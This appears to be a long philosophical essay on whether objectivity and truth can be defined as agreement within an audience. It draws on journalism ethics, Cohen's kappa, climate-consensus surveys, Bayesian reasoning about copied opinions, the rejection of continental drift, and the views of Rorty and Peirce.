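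Whether Alice slept with someone else is like the position of the pieces in a chess game, and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. What the couple had agreed is like the rules. If they had a clear agreement, she broke it, even if she now denies it. If they had none, they are more like two players who discover mid-game that they learned different rules for capturing pawns. Chess players can look up the official rule, but friendships have no rule book. One defender of Circling allowed for this by giving three possible findings: Alice betrayed Bob, she didn't, or the two have standards that nobody can reconcile.

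That seems to be the best answer, because it doesn't treat every disagreement as a sign that there is no fact. The agreement definition does worse. If the audience is Alice and Bob, the share who accept the accusation is 0.5 as long as Alice denies it, so she can prevent it from becoming objective however plain the evidence is. Bringing in a reasonable observer avoids this only because the observer's opinion depends on what Alice did. It also again raises the question of who picks the observer.

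### Reporters and the word "lie"

Newspapers face Bob's problem every day and in public. Daniel Hallin, in a 1986 study of American reporting on the Vietnam War, divided the subjects of news into three spheres. In the sphere of consensus, which would include rescuing children from a flood, journalists feel free to speak for everyone and needn't present an opposing view. In the sphere of legitimate controversy, which includes elections and debates in Congress, they report each side and keep their own opinions out. They treat views in the sphere of deviance as not worth hearing, and ignore or condemn them. Reporters therefore owe neutrality only in the middle sphere, so whoever decides what belongs there also decides which views get a neutral hearing. Hallin thought that in Vietnam objectivity had served "to open wide the channel through which official influence flowed".

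In *The meta-view from meta-nowhere*, John Q (2023), the economist John Quiggin, makes a similar complaint about the coverage of Donald Trump. The post discusses the press critic Jay Rosen's scornful use of "the view from nowhere" for reporters who treat all respectable political positions as equally valid. This is nearly the reverse of what Nagel meant, since such reporters base their stance on what other people think. According to John Q, no major American newspaper had run a straight news story saying that Trump lies. Readers replied that *The Washington Post* had kept a long list of his "false and misleading" claims and that *The New York Times* had printed the word "lies". John Q answered that the *Post*'s approach was a cowardly evasion and that the *Times* had used the word in an analysis piece, not a news report.

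The commenter RichardM in effect used the agreement definition to defend the newspapers. RichardM argued that because politicians disagree about whether Trump was lying, it is not an objective truth that he lied, "even though, of course, he did". This is consistent if "objective" doesn't imply "true". But it makes the politicians the audience, and some of them have a strong interest in the answer. A party can then keep any statement by its leader from being objectively false by refusing to admit that it is false, just as Alice can. Another commenter, MisterMr, objected that this confuses being objective with not taking sides, and leads to the strange conclusion that reality changes if enough people change their minds.

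The journalist Wesley Lowery made the same charge in *The New York Times* in 2020, about reporting on race and the police. He accused news organisations of pretending that facts were still being debated when the truth was clear, and of writing "officer-involved shooting" when they meant that the police had shot someone. The vague phrase keeps a known fact out of the common ground even if nobody disagrees about what happened.

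These critics underrate the case for cautious reporting. A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it's false, and reporters can check records much more easily than beliefs. Caution also protects readers when a reporter is confident but wrong. Some of John Q's commenters added that all politicians say untrue things, that readers disagree about which ones, and that many already think the press is partisan. One commenter who called Ronald Reagan a terrible candidate still thought that a newspaper should say so only on its editorial page, and that only extraordinary circumstances justify anything bolder in the news.

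This is a good defence of avoiding "lie", but not of avoiding "false". A reporter can write that the claim is untrue, that officials told the speaker so on Monday, and that he repeated it on Tuesday. Readers can then judge his honesty. They can't do so if the reporter writes only that critics dispute the claim, because that would be just as accurate if the critics were wrong.

Part of the trouble is that newsrooms have nothing like Rule 201. Hildebrand (2011), in *Pragmatic Objectivity in History, Journalism and Philosophy*, cites the press critics Bill Kovach and Tom Rosenstiel, who found no standard rules of evidence in journalism. Without a way to establish that a claim is beyond reasonable dispute, reporters can fall back on quoting two opponents. Hildebrand describes how producers pick people from the extremes so that the journalist in the middle looks balanced. His remedy, taken partly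 from the historian Thomas Haskell, is to keep detachment but give up neutrality. Detached reporters set aside their own wishes long enough to understand a view they dislike, then say what the evidence supports.

In *Pragmatic News Objectivity*, Ward (1999) proposes judging a report by how well it fits the facts, how well it coheres with what else people have good reason to believe, and how fairly it considers rival views. Ward asks whether a balanced report must include every view or only the credible ones, and who decides which are credible, and admits there is no formula. Still, an editor who has to justify which views to include by these standards can't just count how many politicians are on each side.

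### Signs of a badly drawn scope

The clearest sign that an audience has drawn the scope of debate too narrowly is that a challenger has no way to raise an objection. A party in court can ask for a hearing about a fact that the judge has accepted. If a society of engineers answers every doubt about a formula by asking what right the doubter has to raise it, its members can't find out whether they should still trust the formula. Another bad sign is that members express doubts in private that each of them thinks nobody else shares.

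Sometimes it becomes clear only later that a question was open to debate. Richard Parker, who wrote the introduction to Ward's paper, recalls that economists and economic journalists had treated any mention of capital controls, which are limits on moving money across borders, as anathema. Within months of the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, Western economics writers were exploring their advantages. The crisis was new evidence, and the controls may or may not have been a good idea, but a question that became respectable so quickly was probably open all along.

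The scope of debate is too wide if one interested person can keep a question open just by denying the answer, or if people keep repeating an objection after a good reply without adding anything. People's actions may also show that they consider a question settled. As RichardM notes, satellite navigation relies on a model of the earth as a slightly flattened ball. An editor who uses it to drive to work, and then gives a flat-earther half of a programme on the shape of the earth, doesn't regard the matter as undecided.

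The same audience can make both mistakes at once. John Q imagines reporters who give equal respect to a Flat-earth party and a Round-earth party, and ignore anyone who says the earth is an oblate spheroid. Because they take their list of open questions from the parties, they include a view that measurement ruled out long ago and exclude the one it supports.

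## Measuring agreement and finding out what produced it

Once the council has named its engineers and written down an exact claim about the bridge, it can send out a questionnaire and count the answers, which is all the agreement definition requires. But people who say yes to almost everything will often agree with one another, and the share who agree can change greatly depending on which answers the council leaves out. Even an accurate count doesn't explain why people gave the same answer.

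### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two inspectors judge whether each of the same 100 welds is sound. Each inspector says yes to 90, and they give the same answer on 84.

| | Second says yes | Second says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First says yes | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| First says no | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Agreement on 84 per cent of the welds is only slightly more than chance would produce. If the inspectors had each ticked "sound" 90 times at random, without looking at the welds, both would have ticked it for about 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the welds and neither would have for about 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. They would therefore have agreed on about 82 per cent.

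In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a measure that corrects for this, now known as Cohen's kappa (κ). Let pₒ be the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement to expect by chance. Then:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11.

Kappa is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. For these inspectors, it is about 0.11. This low value makes sense because each inspector rejected ten welds, but they had only two in common, so a repair crew would learn very little from their rejections. If each had accepted 50 welds instead of 90 and they had still agreed on 84, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.68.

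Kappa can also be too low. Suppose that 98 of the 100 welds are sound, and two good inspectors each reject two welds, only one of which is the same. They agree on 98 welds, but chance agreement is about 0.96, so kappa is only 0.49. If both inspectors say yes every time, the formula divides zero by zero. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use kappa with the agreement definition, because the definition deals with single claims that nearly everybody accepts. The council could avoid this problem by mixing the claim about the bridge with twenty others, half of which are known to be false, since an engineer who accepts all of them is probably agreeing regardless of what the claims say.

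Chance is also only one explanation of agreement. Two inspectors who use the same faulty instrument can reach a kappa of 1.

### What to divide by

In the best-known attempt to count scientific agreement, *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*, Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013) rated 11,944 abstracts of papers from 1991 to 2011. Of these, 32.6 per cent endorsed the view that humans are causing global warming, 0.7 per cent rejected it, 0.3 per cent were uncertain and 66.4 per cent took no position. The famous figure of 97 per cent leaves out the abstracts that took no position, since 32.6 is about 97 per cent of the remaining 33.6.

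The latest survey of this kind is *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change* (Lynas, Houlton and Perry, 2021). *Klimakonsens* (Jendrischik, 2026), a German article from November 2026, still takes its headline figure from that survey. Lynas, Houlton and Perry found 88,125 papers published since 2012, drew 3,000 at random, and rated the abstracts without seeing the authors' names or the journals. They then removed 282 papers that weren't about climate science. Of the 2,718 that remained, 845 agreed that humans are causing climate change, 1,869 took no position and four rejected it.

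| Share | Cook and colleagues | Lynas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Endorse, out of all abstracts | 32.6% | 31.1% |
| Endorse, out of those that take a position | 97.1% | 99.5% |
| Don't reject, out of all abstracts | 99.3% | 99.85% |

If θ is 0.9, the claim fails by a long way on the top row and passes easily on the other two. The share of abstracts that endorse it barely differs between the two surveys, although the headline figure rose from 97 to over 99 per cent. (The surveys also used slightly different search terms, so the comparison is rough.)

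The geologist James Powell argued in 2015 for counting everyone who doesn't object as agreeing. Geology papers rarely endorse plate tectonics, the theory that the earth's surface consists of moving plates, explicitly, so a count of explicit endorsements would miss the consensus on it. Several members of Cook's team replied that such papers still endorse the theory implicitly, for instance by discussing how colliding continents build mountains. Lynas and colleagues give results by both methods but prefer Powell's, because they think it very unlikely that researchers who doubted that humans are causing climate change would keep publishing studies of its impacts without ever mentioning their doubts.

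This fits the agreement definition fairly well, since people don't usually defend what they regard as settled. But people are silent for other reasons too. Someone who reconstructs Australian temperatures over 135,000 years from pollen may take no position on modern warming because the paper doesn't need one. So the top row greatly underestimates agreement, and the bottom row counts people who may have no opinion. The middle row seems the fairest, though it assumes that the silent authors are like the others. Cook's team partly checked this by asking authors to rate their own papers. Far fewer, about 35 per cent, said they had taken no position, and 97 per cent of the rest endorsed the human cause.

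The measured level of agreement also depends on how the claim is worded. Only 19 of the abstracts that Lynas and colleagues sampled said explicitly that humans are the main cause of recent warming. The other endorsements said or implied that humans are causing warming, without saying how much. Raters have to decide what counts as implying it, which Lynas and colleagues admit is subjective. The economist Richard Tol criticised Cook's team for not measuring how reliably its raters agreed, which can be done with a statistic such as kappa.

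Lynas and colleagues also looked for dissent. They took words that were more common in the sceptical papers Cook's team had found, such as "cosmic" and "rays", and used them to pick out the 1,000 papers in the whole collection that seemed most likely to be sceptical. Of these, 28 were sceptical. Searching for dissent in this way is good practice when measuring agreement, because a random sample can easily miss a small group.

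All these figures are counts of papers, but agreement under this definition is among people, so a researcher who publishes thirty papers should count once, and a researcher whose papers no journal will print should count too. We also can't tell from the total whether a thousand papers rest on a thousand pieces of evidence or on a single piece that everybody cites. Jendrischik reports that people surveyed in Germany put the agreement among researchers at only 69 per cent on average. If they learned the true figure, they would still need to know how much it should change their minds.

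### What ten acceptances are worth

Suppose ten people each accept a claim with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. Each person is three times as likely to accept the claim if it is true as if it is false, so under Bayes' rule one acceptance multiplies the odds that it is true by 3. If the ten judge independently and all accept it, the odds go up by a factor of 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Someone who began at 1,000 to 1 against the claim would end at about 59 to 1 in favour.

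If nine of them copied the first, the odds go up by a factor of 3, and the same doubter would still be at 333 to 1 against. The nine would have agreed whatever the first person said, so their agreement adds no evidence. The share who accept the claim is 1 in both cases, so the agreement definition treats the cases alike.

In practice an outsider often doesn't know whether people copied. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that everyone copied the first person and a 90 per cent chance that all ten judged independently, whether or not the claim is true. The probability that all ten accept a true claim is:

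0.9 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 0.404.

For a false claim it is:

0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.3 ≈ 0.030.

A one-in-ten chance of copying reduces the ratio from 59,049 to about 13, and even a one-in-a-hundred chance reduces it to about 118. This happens because ten independent people would almost never all accept a false claim, whereas ten people who copy will all accept it whenever the first one does. If the claim is false, copying is nearly always the reason for the unanimity. So anyone who relies on a unanimous verdict would do better to investigate where the opinions came from than to look for an eleventh person who agrees.

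A group with one dissenter can provide better evidence than a unanimous group. Suppose nine independent people accept the claim and one refuses. The refusal divides the odds by 7, since a person refuses with probability 0.1 if the claim is true and 0.7 if it is false, but the ten responses together still raise the odds by a factor of about 2,800. With a threshold of 0.95, the agreement definition counts the claim as objective for ten people who all agree because they copied, but not for these ten, whose opinions are far better evidence. Large groups will seldom be unanimous even about something they know. Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, considers 100 people who are each 95 per cent likely to believe a claim. The chance that all of them believe it is less than 1 per cent, but the chance that at least 90 do is about 99 per cent.

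The philosopher Alvin Goldman, whose argument Miller discusses, compares people who copy an opinion to followers of a guru. If a thousand followers believe whatever the guru says, their agreement doesn't make the guru's opinion more credible. Goldman adds that a follower who thinks critically about the opinion before accepting it does make it more credible, because that follower might have rejected a mistake.

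Miller thinks Goldman's demand for independence is too simple. People who argue with one another, or who divide up a difficult problem and rely on one another's results, often do better than people who work alone, although they are no longer independent. This is a fair objection to counting only independent opinions, and it is consistent with the arithmetic. Suppose the ten argue for a week and reach a joint verdict, which would favour a true claim 99 per cent of the time and a false one 1 per cent of the time. A favourable verdict multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 99. That is much better than copying, but it is one piece of evidence, and anyone who multiplied by 99 for each of the ten would be badly overconfident.

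### Seeing what other people think

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested what happens when people merely see one another's answers. They recruited 144 students in Zurich, who sat in separate cubicles in groups of twelve. The students answered six questions whose exact answers they probably didn't know, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006 (198) and how long the Swiss-Italian border is (734 kilometres).

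Lorenz and colleagues had each student answer each question five times. For two questions the students learned nothing about the others' answers, for two they saw the group's average after each round, and for two they saw everybody's estimates. The researchers paid them for every estimate within 40 per cent of the truth, and paid more for closer estimates. Since the payment didn't depend on what the others said, nobody had a financial reason to conform.

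Students who saw the others' answers moved towards one another, while those who saw nothing hardly did. But the groups' average estimates got no significantly closer to the truth. (Lorenz and colleagues used the geometric mean, because a few enormous guesses distort an ordinary average.) When a group's twelve estimates are put in order, the truth ideally lies in the middle, with six on each side. It lay about one place nearer the end when students saw the others' answers than when they saw nothing. Students who saw the answers also became more confident than those who didn't.

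This weakens the case for treating agreement as a reason for confidence. Suppose the claim is that there were between 100 and 200 murders in Switzerland. After five rounds, more members of a group might accept it and feel sure enough not to ask for a defence, so it could become objective for them even though nobody had learned anything about Swiss crime.

The result is less bleak for the students themselves. Lorenz and colleagues rely on a theorem about averages:

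average individual error = error of the group's average + diversity.

All three terms are averages of squared distances, and diversity is how far people's estimates are from the group's own average. Suppose the truth is 20 and two people guess 10 and 28. Their average is 19, which has an error of 1. Their individual errors are 100 and 64, or 82 on average, and the diversity is 81. If they move to 18 and 20, their average is still 19, but the average individual error falls to 2 and the diversity to 1. So if diversity falls and the group's error stays the same, members' estimates have improved on average. Seeing other people's answers therefore helps a person who wants a better estimate, but it misleads an outsider who takes the narrow range as a sign that the group has found the truth.

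Groups sometimes improve too. Lorenz and colleagues note that the error of the groups' averages fell slightly, especially when students saw an average. Most first guesses were too low, and a few huge ones pulled the ordinary average far above the truth. On the murder question the median first guess was 170 and the ordinary average was 838, so a student who moved slightly towards the average came closer to the true figure of 198, while one who moved a long way overshot it. On other questions the same information might lead people away from the truth from the start, so the effect probably depends a good deal on their first guesses.

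*The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) questions whether the main result holds more widely. Earlier researchers had studied groups whose members answer anonymous questionnaires, see statistics or arguments from the previous round, and answer again. Rowe, Wright and McColl found in 2005 that people became more accurate with either kind of feedback than with none. Lorenz and colleagues found weaker effects on easier questions. Influence therefore doesn't always make a group's judgement worse, but the experiment by Lorenz and colleagues does show that opinions can converge, and people can grow more confident, without the group's answer getting better. Asking people before and after they talk to one another at least shows how their answers changed.

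### Would aliens agree?

Even perfectly independent agreement might not be the same as objectivity. Worley's post *Physics is Ultimately Subjective* treats objectivity as a mistaken name for strong agreement. In the comments, gjm gives an example of agreement without objectivity and one of objectivity without agreement.

In one of them, gjm imagines a kind of art whose merits all humans happen to agree on, though nobody knows exactly what they are responding to. Under the agreement definition, "this picture is more beautiful than that one" would be as objective for humanity as any result in physics, but gjm would not call it objective at all.

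The other example is a set of scientific questions on which people disagree along political lines, such as how well masks or vaccines work against Covid-19, or how temperatures will change over the next fifty years for a given pattern of industrial activity. The answers depend on viruses and the atmosphere, as in physics, but people agree about them no more than they do about art. People still argue about climate. The American Geophysical Union's press release *Scientists reaffirm ‘incontrovertible’ evidence of human influence on climate* (2026) describes a major review that found the evidence for human-caused warming stronger than ever, despite a United States government report that questioned the science.

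Lynas and colleagues cite a count that 139 of the 535 members of Congress in 2021 refused to acknowledge the evidence of human-caused climate change. At most 74 per cent of Congress can therefore have accepted that humans are causing climate change. With θ at 0.9, the claim wasn't objective for Congress, even though people who publish on the subject agreed on it almost unanimously.

gjm explains the difference between the art and the physics by imagining that intelligent aliens are about to visit. gjm would happily bet that the aliens will agree with us about what happens when someone puts magnets and small iron balls in a particular arrangement. gjm would be much less willing to bet that they will agree with us about how beautiful a picture is, even if all humans agree about its beauty.

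Worley replied that people would still judge the art by whether they liked it, so universal agreement would make it resemble physics in only one respect. This is true, but it seems to concede gjm's point, because if the art and physics still differ when agreement is equally strong, something other than the strength of the agreement distinguishes them.

The bet has to be about aliens who understand the question, since aliens who had never heard of chess wouldn't agree that White can force checkmate. Once they knew the rules, they could work out the answer as well as anyone. They could also accept that all humans find a certain picture beautiful, because that's a fact about humans, just as the runners could accept that three of the five people in the room felt cold. But they might get the magnets wrong if they were careless, so the test is whether competent beings with very different minds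 would reach the same answer if they investigated properly.

Nobody can hold this vote, but people can still have good reasons to expect a particular result. The iron balls will move in the same way whoever watches them, and the aliens will presumably see where they end up. The beauty of the picture may depend on human eyes, brains and upbringing, which the aliens lack. Anyone who predicts the result is therefore relying on an opinion about what the answer depends on, which is very close to Nagel's idea of objectivity.

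### Agreement as evidence

gjm's own view is the usual one, that agreement is evidence of objectivity and isn't what the word means. An answer that doesn't depend on the people who ask is one possible explanation of their agreement, but there are others.

This view explains why copied opinions are worth less than independent ones. The agreement definition leaves this unexplained. If objectivity were simply agreement, how people came to agree wouldn't matter, just as the length of a table doesn't depend on how somebody measured it.

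A defender of the definition can answer the art example by widening the audience, as a follower of Rorty would with the cold room. Once the aliens joined, the judgement about beauty would stop being objective, while the claim about the magnets would remain so. This classifies both correctly and still defines objectivity as agreement.

Widening the audience doesn't help with politically divided questions, because adding more people who have taken sides won't produce agreement. The defender has to narrow the audience instead, perhaps to researchers who have studied the evidence. So the defender needs a rule that includes aliens when the question is about pictures and excludes politicians when it is about the atmosphere. The obvious rule, to choose people whose opinions would respond to the thing in question and who wouldn't share a source of error, makes sense only if there is something for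 them to get right. Agreement among such people would be excellent evidence, which is gjm's view again. We also can't survey an audience that includes aliens, so the definition loses its main attraction, which was that people could apply it.

Another repair is to give the audience more information. The philosopher Dagfinn Føllesdal develops an idea of this kind in reply to the sociologist Johan Galtung, who had proposed defining objectivity through observations that give the same result when one person repeats them and when different people make them. Føllesdal (2020), in *Objectivity*, objects that psychologists rightly use reports of what people feel or see, which nobody else can observe directly. More importantly, someone can give a distorted picture by selecting data that everyone would confirm and leaving out the rest. For example, a council could publish ten accurate measurements of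 its bridge and withhold two worrying ones.

Føllesdal calls a report or other presentation objective if the beliefs and attitudes it creates would not change with full knowledge of the issue. Nobody has full knowledge, so in practice one asks whether the writer left out anything that would change the audience's mind. A supporter of the agreement definition could borrow this test and require that a claim would stay settled if the audience learned everything relevant. That would deal with the withheld measurements and probably with many of the political disputes, but not with the art, since people might know everything about a picture and still love it for reasons peculiar to humans. And again, one could no longer simply count the agreement.

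### When knowledge explains the agreement

If agreement is evidence, people need a way to judge how good that evidence is. Miller argues that outsiders who can't check a claim directly may infer that it is true from researchers' agreement when shared knowledge is the best explanation of that agreement, which means ruling out other explanations.

Agreement may instead come from luck. A person who looks at a stopped clock at the right moment has a true belief about the time but doesn't know what time it is. Agreement may also come from a bias that everybody shares and nobody is likely to notice, or from reasons that have nothing to do with evidence. In 1956 leading geneticists signed a report on atomic radiation for the US National Academy of Sciences, although they disagreed strongly about what levels were safe. According to the historian John Beatty, whom Miller cites, they wanted to appear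 united because they feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject and because they thought the public coped badly with uncertainty.

Miller proposes three conditions, each a matter of degree. The parties must share standards of evidence and basic ways of describing the subject, or they may be agreeing only on words. At the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo, delegates endorsed a document with phrases such as "reproductive rights", which countries could interpret differently. Sharing standards doesn't require agreement about everything. Physicists interpret quantum mechanics in incompatible ways but all use the same equations, and Miller would limit their consensus to what the equations imply about observations.

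The agreement must also rest on several kinds of evidence that all seem to point the same way, with no contrary evidence ignored or suppressed. Miller says "seem" because experts weigh evidence by various methods, which can give different results.

Miller's remaining condition is social diversity. Suppose studies of every type find that secondhand smoke doesn't cause lung cancer, but tobacco companies paid for all of them. The evidence is varied, but the companies' money explains the agreement better than knowledge does. A consensus that included researchers with no ties to the industry would be more trustworthy. Miller also thinks that people from different backgrounds will notice assumptions that nobody had thought to question, as does Longino, who made open criticism a condition of a good scientific community.

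A diverse audience also needs varied evidence, because unrelated interests can lead people to the same conclusion. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. An eminent researcher had apparently refuted the rival theory that bacteria caused them, and physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in. Drug companies earned more from patients who took antacids for life than they would have from a single course of antibiotics. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and then cured himself. He and Robin Warren later won a Nobel Prize for their work.

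If a claim fails the conditions, an outsider shouldn't count the researchers' agreement as a further reason to believe it. The claim may still be true, and the researchers may have excellent reasons for it.

### The rejection of continental drift

The conditions are easiest to assess in a case where the answer is now known. In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single mass and had since drifted apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and Wegener pointed to matching rocks and fossils on both sides of the Atlantic and traces of ancient ice sheets in lands that are now warm. By the 1930s most geologists in North America, and many elsewhere, had rejected the idea. Nobody polled American geologists of the time, but "The continents have not moved" was presumably objective for them.

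They had good arguments. Wegener had suggested forces that might push continents, and the English geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these were far too weak. Jeffreys was right about those forces, but his calculation didn't rule out other causes. The British geologist Arthur Holmes soon suggested that slow currents in the hot rock beneath might move the continents.

The American geologists who rejected Wegener's theory largely had shared standards. They used the same methods to map rocks and date fossils. In her history of the episode, Naomi Oreskes argued that they also shared strong views about how to do science, and thought Wegener had started with a theory and gone looking for support. Europeans were often more tolerant of this approach. The Americans' shared standards therefore contributed to their dismissal of the theory, and gave them little protection against a mistake.

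Their agreement was weakest on the evidence. To explain how the same land animals and plants came to live on both sides of an ocean, opponents of drift proposed land bridges that had later sunk. But measurements of gravity suggested that continents consist of lighter rock floating on denser rock, and a land bridge made of the lighter rock couldn't easily sink. So the fossils seemed to require bridges that the gravity measurements seemed to rule out, and drift would have explained both findings. Jeffreys's calculation, however, counted against drift. An outsider in 1930 could have seen that the lines of evidence didn't converge, although an opponent of drift might have replied that someone would eventually solve the problem with the bridges.

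The group also wasn't very diverse. Much of the best evidence was in the southern continents, which few American geologists had visited. Alexander du Toit, a South African who had compared the rocks of Africa and South America in person, became one of Wegener's chief supporters. Counting only Americans left out many of the people best placed to object. And most geologists couldn't check Jeffreys's physics themselves, so to the extent that they relied on it, agreement among a thousand of them was little more evidence than Jeffreys's opinion alone.

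A careful outsider who applied the conditions in 1930 could have concluded only that the geologists' agreement was weak evidence and that the question of whether continents move was still open. It's also easier to find the flaws in a consensus after it has collapsed, and one case can't show how often someone applying the conditions would wrongly doubt a consensus that was right.

The evidence that changed geologists' minds came mostly from new methods. In the 1950s researchers studied the magnetism of ancient rocks, which records the direction of the earth's magnetic field when they formed, and found that the continents must have changed position. In the 1960s others found matching magnetic stripes on the two sides of the ridges that run along the ocean floor, as one would expect if new floor forms at the ridge and spreads outwards. Evidence from earthquakes also supported this explanation.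 By about 1970 most geologists had accepted that the continents move, and their agreement rested on several kinds of evidence that supported the same conclusion. Under the agreement definition, "the continents have not moved" was objective for one generation of American geologists and its denial was objective for the next, even though the continents were moving the whole time and the Atlantic widened by roughly a metre.

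## What the word "true" still has to do

An American geologist in 1930 could have told a colleague, "We all agree that the continents don't move, but that may be false." This would have been good advice, and any account of "objective" and "true" has to let people say it.

The agreement definition lets them, provided that it defines only "objective". It wouldn't if "true" were defined in the same way, so that a claim is true for an audience when the audience has settled on it. A claim is false when its denial is true, so "that is false" would mean that the geologists had settled on the denial. An audience can't normally settle on both a claim and its denial, so geologists who knew that they all agreed would know that they weren't wrong, and the second half of the sentence would contradict the first.

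Treating settled claims as true leads to another contradiction, because people use "it is true that the air is at 19 degrees" and "the air is at 19 degrees" interchangeably. Suppose five people have settled on 19 because their thermometer is stuck, and the air is at 16. If what they settled on is true, the air is at both 19 and 16. Someone could avoid this by denying that the air is really at 16, but then the room would get three degrees colder if the five settled on 16 instead.

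Rorty didn't define truth as agreement, though his line about what your contemporaries let you get away with saying can be misread that way. In *Consequences of Pragmatism*, Rorty (1982) wrote that we shouldn't expect a philosophically interesting theory of truth. Knowles (2026), in *Pragmatism, Truth, and Naturalism*, notes that Rorty also called it "weird" and "pointless" to say that a statement can be true for one person and false for another just because they use it differently.

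Anyone who still wants to explain truth by agreement has to bring in a second audience. "We all agree, and it may be false" would then mean that we agree but some other audience may not. That is coherent, but it matters a great deal who that other audience is.

### Who won the Super Bowl

The economist Scott Sumner, following Rorty, took the relevant audience to be the majority at some later date. In February 2016 he wrote that someone who calls X true, although most people think it false, is implicitly forecasting that most people will eventually accept X. David Henderson, another economist, replied the next day in a post on Econlib (2016). He asked whether Denver or Carolina had won the recent Super Bowl and whether Abraham Lincoln lived in the 19th century, then added "Are you sure?" and "QED".

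Sumner said he was sure, but couldn't see what Henderson had proved. He had a point, since being sure of something doesn't make it true. One commenter, Daniel Kuehn, added that a pragmatist and a believer in the correspondence theory of truth would both answer yes to Henderson's questions, so the answers don't favour either view. Bob Murphy suggested asking instead whether there is a correct answer to the question about Lincoln, and Henderson agreed that this was a better question.

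The football example is a stronger objection to the forecast reading than Henderson made it. Another commenter mentioned reports that the losing team's unused victory merchandise ends up in poor countries. Suppose everyone in a remote town has a shirt calling Carolina the champions, and nearly all of them believe it. One resident saw the match and says, "It's true that Denver won, though hardly anyone here thinks so." On Sumner's reading, she is forecasting that her neighbours will come to agree. But she can consistently add that they never will, because none of them cares enough to check. She might also expect a popular film to convince everyone that a third team won, yet she wouldn't call that claim true. So calling a claim true is different from forecasting that people will come to believe it.

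A weaker version of Sumner's idea is plausible. People who assert something unpopular usually expect that anyone who looked at the evidence would agree with them. But the resident expects this because she already thinks that Denver won and that the recordings show it.

Some of Henderson's readers thought he had picked a bad example. One objected that football is a made-up game with made-up criteria for winning, so its winner can't be an objective truth. People did make up the rules, but which team scored more points under them doesn't depend on later opinion. Another reader asked who would have won if a journalist discovered in fifty years that somebody had fixed the match and the league never ruled on it. People would then have to decide whether "won" means having the higher official score or winning a fair contest. With either meaning, the answer would depend on what happened in 2016.

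### A better audience or only a later one

Rorty thought that people use "true" in several ways that have no common core. They use it to endorse what someone has said, and to move between talking about a sentence and talking about the world, as in "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white", which philosophers call the disquotational use. They also use it as a caution. When someone says that a belief is justified but perhaps not true, Rorty took them to mean that a better audience might reject it. He thought we can always imagine an audience that is better informed or more imaginative, and that has thought of alternatives the present one hasn't considered.

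This makes sense of "we all agree, and it may be false", as long as "better" means more than "later". Suppose the five people with the stuck thermometer bring in a second one on Monday and agree on 16 degrees. By Tuesday the second thermometer is gone, and five newcomers read the stuck one and agree on 19. The air stayed at 16 the whole time. Tuesday's audience is later, but nobody would say it corrected Monday's.

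The natural explanation is that Monday's audience was better informed, but people can only be informed of what is true. People who have read a hundred forged letters aren't better informed about who wrote them. Imagination alone doesn't help either, since an imaginative audience may come up with more false ideas.

Two readers of Sumner's blog argued about this in 2009. In TheMoneyIllusion's *Persuading our Peers*, Sumner had asked what criteria economists use in deciding what to let one another get away with, and listed elegance, logic and coherence among others. William Stoddard replied that a civil engineer's peers may accept a design for a bridge that then falls down. A reader called Charles, defending Rorty, answered that if engineers replace their old methods with new ones and fewer bridges fall, we can call the new methods better, but saying that they correspond more closely to reality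 adds nothing.

Charles may be right that the word "correspond" adds nothing here. But if the engineers liked their new methods much more and just as many bridges fell, he presumably wouldn't call the new methods better. So he relies on a fact about bridges, that fewer of them fall, which the engineers' approval doesn't affect.

A follower of Rorty can instead list features of a good audience that don't mention truth, such as having made more measurements, heard more objections and compared more alternatives. People can use this list to rank audiences before they know who is right. But it doesn't replace truth, because an audience with every feature on the list can still say, "We all agree, and it may be false." On Rorty's account, this means that a still better audience may disagree. An even better audience may then disagree with that one, and the verdicts might alternate forever. If "false"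 simply meant "rejected by a better audience", nothing would then settle whether the claim was true or false.

### The end of inquiry

Charles Peirce, who founded pragmatism, in effect defined truth as agreement within a final audience. In "How to Make Our Ideas Clear" (1878), he wrote that "the truth" means the opinion that everyone who investigates is fated to agree on in the end. This demands much more than the agreement definition does, because no actual group's agreement is enough. However large or competent the group, its members may not have investigated for long enough. Even if the geologists of 1930 all agreed, they could still be wrong in Peirce's sense, because inquiry went on and later geologists rejected their view.

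One of Henderson's commenters, Philo, noticed that Sumner's forecast was roughly Peirce's theory, and objected that "eventually" could mean next year or in five billion years. Public opinion will probably change over time, and there will be none once humans die out. Peirce can largely avoid this objection because his more careful statements are about what inquirers would find if they went on, not what they will find, so it doesn't matter if something stops them.

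The harder objection concerns facts that leave no traces. J Mann, also commenting on Henderson's post, gives the example of the claim that the number of grains of sand within 15 kilometres of the Empire State Building is odd at this instant. Most people think this claim is either true or false. But nobody has counted the grains, and by tomorrow wind and traffic will have moved some across the boundary, so inquirers could work on the question for a million years without answering it.

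Peirce had thought of cases like this, including lost books and forgotten details of history. He answered that we can't be sure any particular question would stay unanswered forever, since people have solved problems that once looked hopeless. That is a fair warning against giving up, but it isn't a reason to think that an answer about the sand exists only if someone could recover it.

If the number was odd, that is why people who had counted properly at the time would have got an odd number. Saying instead that the number was odd if they would have got that result is plausible, but it reverses the explanation. What ideal inquirers would agree on can also differ from what is true when the claim is about inquiry itself. "Nobody will ever investigate how many grains there were" is very probably true, yet people who had investigated for as long as it took would reject it, since they would have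 done the investigating.

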